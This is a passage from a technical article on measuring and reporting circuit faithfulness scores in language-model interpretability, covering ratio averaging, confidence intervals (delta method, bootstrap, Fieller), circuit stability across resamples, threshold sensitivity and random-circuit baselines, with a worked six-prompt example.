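Researchers should publish the score with the measurements behind it, an uncertainty interval, and the scores of random circuits for comparison. A reader who sees only "95%" can't tell whether large errors offset each other to produce it.

### One calculation from start to finish

Take six prompts, with a metric in logits:

| Prompt | Gap | Recovered | Raw error | Score |
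|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 90% |
| 2 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 110% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.4 | +0.4 | 110% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | 400% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.2 | −0.6 | 87.5% |
| Total | 21 | 20 | −1.0 | |

Six prompts are far too few for a real test, but they let a reader check every step by hand.

The ratio of means is 20/21, or 95%. Over the whole set, the circuit recovers nearly all of the model's advantage over the baseline.

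The mean of ratios is 141%, a value that describes none of the prompts. Without prompt 5, it would be 89.5%. A large difference between the mean of ratios and the ratio of means is a reason to check for prompts with small gaps.

The median score is 100%, so the circuit overshoots on as many prompts as it undershoots. No prompt scores 100%, and the nearest scores are 90% and 110%.

The absolute errors add up to 4 logits, or 19% of the total gap. The ratio of means is still 95% because 1.5 logits of overshoot offset most of the 2.5 logits of undershoot. Prompt 3 accounts for more than a third of the absolute error, although prompt 5 has by far the most extreme score.

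### A standard error for the ratio of means

The 95% would have been different with six other prompts. To estimate by how much, call the ratio of means R and suppose that its true value, over all the prompts that researchers could have used, is ρ. Then

R − ρ = mean(rᵢ − ρ·Δᵢ) / mean(Δᵢ),

where rᵢ is again the recovered amount on prompt i and Δᵢ is the gap. The numerator is an ordinary average, so it has an ordinary standard error. The *delta method* uses R in place of the unknown ρ and treats the average gap as if it were known exactly, which gives

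standard error of R ≈ sd(rᵢ − R·Δᵢ) / (√n · |mean Δ|).

The quantity rᵢ − R·Δᵢ is the difference between what the circuit recovers on a prompt and what it would recover there if it scored exactly R. For the six prompts, these differences are −0.21, 0.74, −1.36, 0.59, 0.61 and −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.81. Dividing by √6 gives 0.33 logits, and dividing that by the average gap of 3.5 gives 0.095, or about 9.5 percentage points.

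With so few prompts, a 95% interval extends about 2.57 standard errors in each direction, rather than the usual 1.96. The interval therefore runs from 71% to 120%. We can't tell from these data whether the circuit passes an 85% threshold, or whether it overshoots or undershoots the model on average.

The same calculation for the mean of ratios gives a standard error of 53 percentage points. More prompts may not make an interval based on that standard error trustworthy. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) simulated several kinds of confidence interval for a ratio. Increasing the sample from 20 to 500 pairs of measurements made the intervals based on the mean of ratios accurate in fewer cases, because the estimate was biased and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Trimming the most extreme ratios made the estimate less variable but didn't remove the bias.

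### Resampling whole prompts

The *bootstrap* estimates the same uncertainty by simulation:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the n in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Add up the recovered amounts and the gaps of the drawn prompts, and divide one total by the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

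For example, a draw of prompts 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 gives 22.1/22, or 100%, while a draw of prompts 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives 16/19, or 84%.

When prompts are resampled to estimate the standard error, each prompt's recovered amount has to stay paired with its own gap. The two usually rise and fall together, which makes the ratio of their totals steadier than either total. Resampling them separately would give a standard error of about 29 percentage points in the example instead of 9.5.

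If the prompts come from a few sentence templates, it makes more sense to resample whole templates than individual prompts. Otherwise, a thousand variations on one sentence count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

The bootstrap can't make up for a tiny test set. Six prompts give only 462 distinct bootstrap resamples, and Franz found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value slightly too often with fewer than 15 pairs.

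### When the interval has no end

The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap both fail when the average gap is close to zero. *Fieller's method* (1940) treats the average gap as uncertain. Its interval contains every value of ρ for which the average of rᵢ − ρ·Δᵢ does not differ significantly from zero. For the six prompts, the interval runs from 68% to 125%. It is wider than the delta-method interval and extends further above 95% than below it.

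Now suppose the average gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When ρ is very large, ρ·Δᵢ is much larger than rᵢ, so the test effectively checks whether the average gap differs from zero. It finds no significant difference, so the data can't rule out that value of ρ, any larger one, or the corresponding negative ones, and the interval has no upper or lower end.

For example, suppose the average gap on a large test set is 0.1 logits and the average recovered amount is 0.3 logits, each with a standard error of 0.1 and with independent errors. The score is 300%, but Fieller's method rules out only the values between −277% and 66%. If the average recovered amount is also 0.1, the score is 100% and the method rules out nothing. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) notes that people often find such results counter-intuitive.

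An infinite interval is still correct here. Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The ordinary bootstrap always gives finite limits, so it can make a meaningless score look meaningful. Hwang's variant avoids this by bootstrapping Fieller's test instead of the quotient.

Franz considers the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap acceptable for 95% intervals if the standard error of the average denominator is less than a third of that average. In the six-prompt example, the average gap is 3.5 and its standard error is 0.72, about a fifth of the average, so either method is acceptable by this rule.

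A paper should also list the tasks whose intervals are infinite. Franz warns that leaving them out can lower the true confidence level of the remaining intervals.

### How many prompts are enough?

Social scientists have long used a quotient of the same form. *Causal mediation analysis* asks how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Let a be the effect of the cause on the mediator, b the effect of the mediator on the outcome, and c′ the direct effect that bypasses the mediator. The *proportion mediated* is then

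ab / (ab + c′).

The denominator is the total effect and corresponds to the gap. The numerator is the part of that effect that passes through the mediator and corresponds to what the circuit recovers. If the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the proportion can fall below 0 or rise above 1, much as S can when parts of a model oppose each other.

Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, tested the proportion mediated on simulated data with samples of 10 to 1,000. With at least 500 observations and a medium or large direct effect, its bias stayed within 5% of the true value. With a small or zero direct effect, the bias could exceed 5% even at 1,000 observations. Larger samples didn't consistently give narrower intervals. They cite an earlier simulation with samples of 10 to 5,000, Mackinnon, Warsi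 and Dwyer's *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures*, for the rule that the proportion needs about 500 observations. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found 21 papers that didn't meet this guideline because they estimated the proportion from fewer than 500 participants.

The number 500 doesn't apply to circuits, because the score's reliability depends on how clearly the denominator differs from zero. In one setting that Miočević and colleagues simulated, a, b and c′ are all 0.14, so the total effect is about 0.16. That is 3.5 standard errors from zero with 500 observations, where the standard error is about 0.045, but only 1.6 with 100 observations. In the six-prompt example, the average gap is already 4.9 standard errors from zero.

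Franz's rule can be turned into a sample size. The standard error of the average gap is below a third of that average if

n > 9 · (sd of the gaps / average gap)².

With the example's standard deviation of 1.77 and an average gap of 0.35 instead of 3.5, this requires about 230 prompts. That is enough to make the interval valid, but a narrow interval may require many more.

### A fixed circuit or a new one each time?

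All the intervals so far treat the circuit as fixed. They show how the score of one set of edges might change with other test prompts. But researchers also use prompts to find the circuit, and other prompts might have led them to a different set of edges.

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in the circuit itself. They reran the whole search on each of 100 resamples of each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Across three tasks and three models, the index averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

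The circuits' behaviour was also imperfect but varied less. On average, a circuit's output differed from the model's on 44% of prompts, with a standard deviation between resamples of roughly 5 percentage points, about an eighth of the average. This is an error rate rather than a normalized score, so we can't use it to estimate how much S would vary. But it shows that a circuit's edges can change considerably while its overall performance changes little.

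Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar on their copying task. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens, and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on all the tokens. In four of the five models, the edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance on their own. We therefore can't infer from a narrow interval for the score that no other edges could do the job, or from a low Jaccard index that the score is unreliable.

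Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between *resampling variance*, in which new data lead to a new circuit, and *sample-wise variance*, in which one circuit's score differs between prompts. The claim determines which of them an interval should cover. Resampling the test prompts is enough to support "this circuit scores 95%". To support "this method finds circuits that score 95%", researchers need to repeat the search on resampled data and score each new circuit on prompts that the search didn't use.

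Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A single cut-off is hard to apply to circuits of different sizes. When they compared search settings on one Llama model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge have an index of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the cut-off.

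### A few points near a cut-off

Uncertainty of a few percentage points matters most when a paper converts scores into a yes or no, or reports the smallest circuit that reaches a target. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, gives an example from IOI. He trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same additional text. One received ordinary training, and the other received *adversarial* training, in which small disturbances to the input, chosen to cause as much error as possible, teach the model to resist them. Both copies still chose the right name more than 99% of the time. Elimadi then scored circuits of increasing size on 200 prompts:

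| Edges | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

At a cut-off of 85%, both models need 1,000 edges. At 90%, the ordinary model needs 4,000 and the adversarially trained one 1,000. At 95%, the ordinary model needs 16,000 and the adversarially trained one 2,000. Depending on the cut-off, the ordinary model therefore appears to need the same number of edges as the adversarially trained one, four times as many, or eight times as many.

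The ordinary model's score rises by only 4 points between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the number of edges needed to reach 90%. Going by the rounded scores, the model would reach 90% at 2,000 edges if every score were one point higher, at 8,000 if every score were one point lower, and at 16,000 if every score were two points lower.

Errors of that size are plausible with 200 prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also used test sets of 200, and its resampled scores typically imply a standard error of about 2 points if their differences are roughly normal. The models and tasks were different, so this is only a rough guide to Elimadi's error.

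The result at 95% also depends on Elimadi's choice to count the first size at which a circuit reaches the target. The adversarially trained model reaches 97% at 2,000 edges but falls back to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, this model would need 8,000 edges, and the eightfold difference would shrink to twofold. The fourfold difference at 90% would not change.

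Elimadi found a difference in the same direction at 90% and 95% in three other adversarially trained models that passed his checks, and in a pair trained on different text. This makes it more likely that the ordinary model needs more edges, but it doesn't establish how many more. The sizes he tested roughly double at each step, so "4,000" means between 2,001 and 4,000.

A plot of the score against circuit size, with an interval at each size, would show how the score changes with size and how uncertain it is. To compare two circuits or two models, researchers should use the same resampled prompts for both and report an interval for the difference in scores, since a hard set of prompts may lower both.

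### Random circuits of equal size

An interval doesn't show whether a score is impressive. A circuit that contains most of a model's edges may score well whichever edges they are, so the natural comparison is with random circuits of the same size, tested in the same way.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formally tests whether a circuit is closer to the model than a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90%. If the true share were below 90%, the chance of beating 29 random circuits in a row would be less than 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so a circuit that beats all 29 passes at the usual 5% level. The test needs a measure of distance from the model, such as the absolute raw error, because a random circuit shouldn't win by scoring 300%.

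The difficulty of the test depends on how researchers draw the random circuits. Edges chosen at random from the whole model often form no complete path from input to output. If the ablated edges carry values from the corrupted prompt, such a circuit scores exactly 0%, and beating it means little. Random circuits built from complete paths are a fairer control. If the researchers picked their own circuit as the best of several, they should pick the random ones in the same way.

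### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a file with three numbers for each prompt: the metric of the full model, the baseline and the circuit. Anyone can then recompute the score with another formula or order of averaging. The paper itself should give:

- **The three raw averages**, with the metric and its units. If the baseline in the six-prompt example averages 0.20 logits, these are 3.70 for the model, 0.20 for the baseline and 3.53 for the circuit. The gap and the recovered amount alone wouldn't let a reader compute the plain ratio m(C)/m(M).
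- **The baseline and the ablation**, including what replaces the missing activations, and whether only the chosen edges stay intact or every edge that leaves a chosen component.
- **The order of averaging**, as a formula. The example scores 95% or 141% depending on it.
- **The distribution of gaps and raw errors**, preferably as a plot of one against the other with signs kept. It should be possible to see that one gap in the example is only 0.2 and that the largest error is −1.5 logits.
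- **Exclusions**, with the rule, the number of prompts it removed, and the score without it. Dropping prompt 5 for its small gap changes the ratio of means from 95% to 92%, and the mean of ratios from 141% to 89.5%.
- **An interval**, with the method and what was resampled: test prompts, templates or the whole search.
- **Random circuits of equal size**, with the way of drawing them, their number and the range of their scores.
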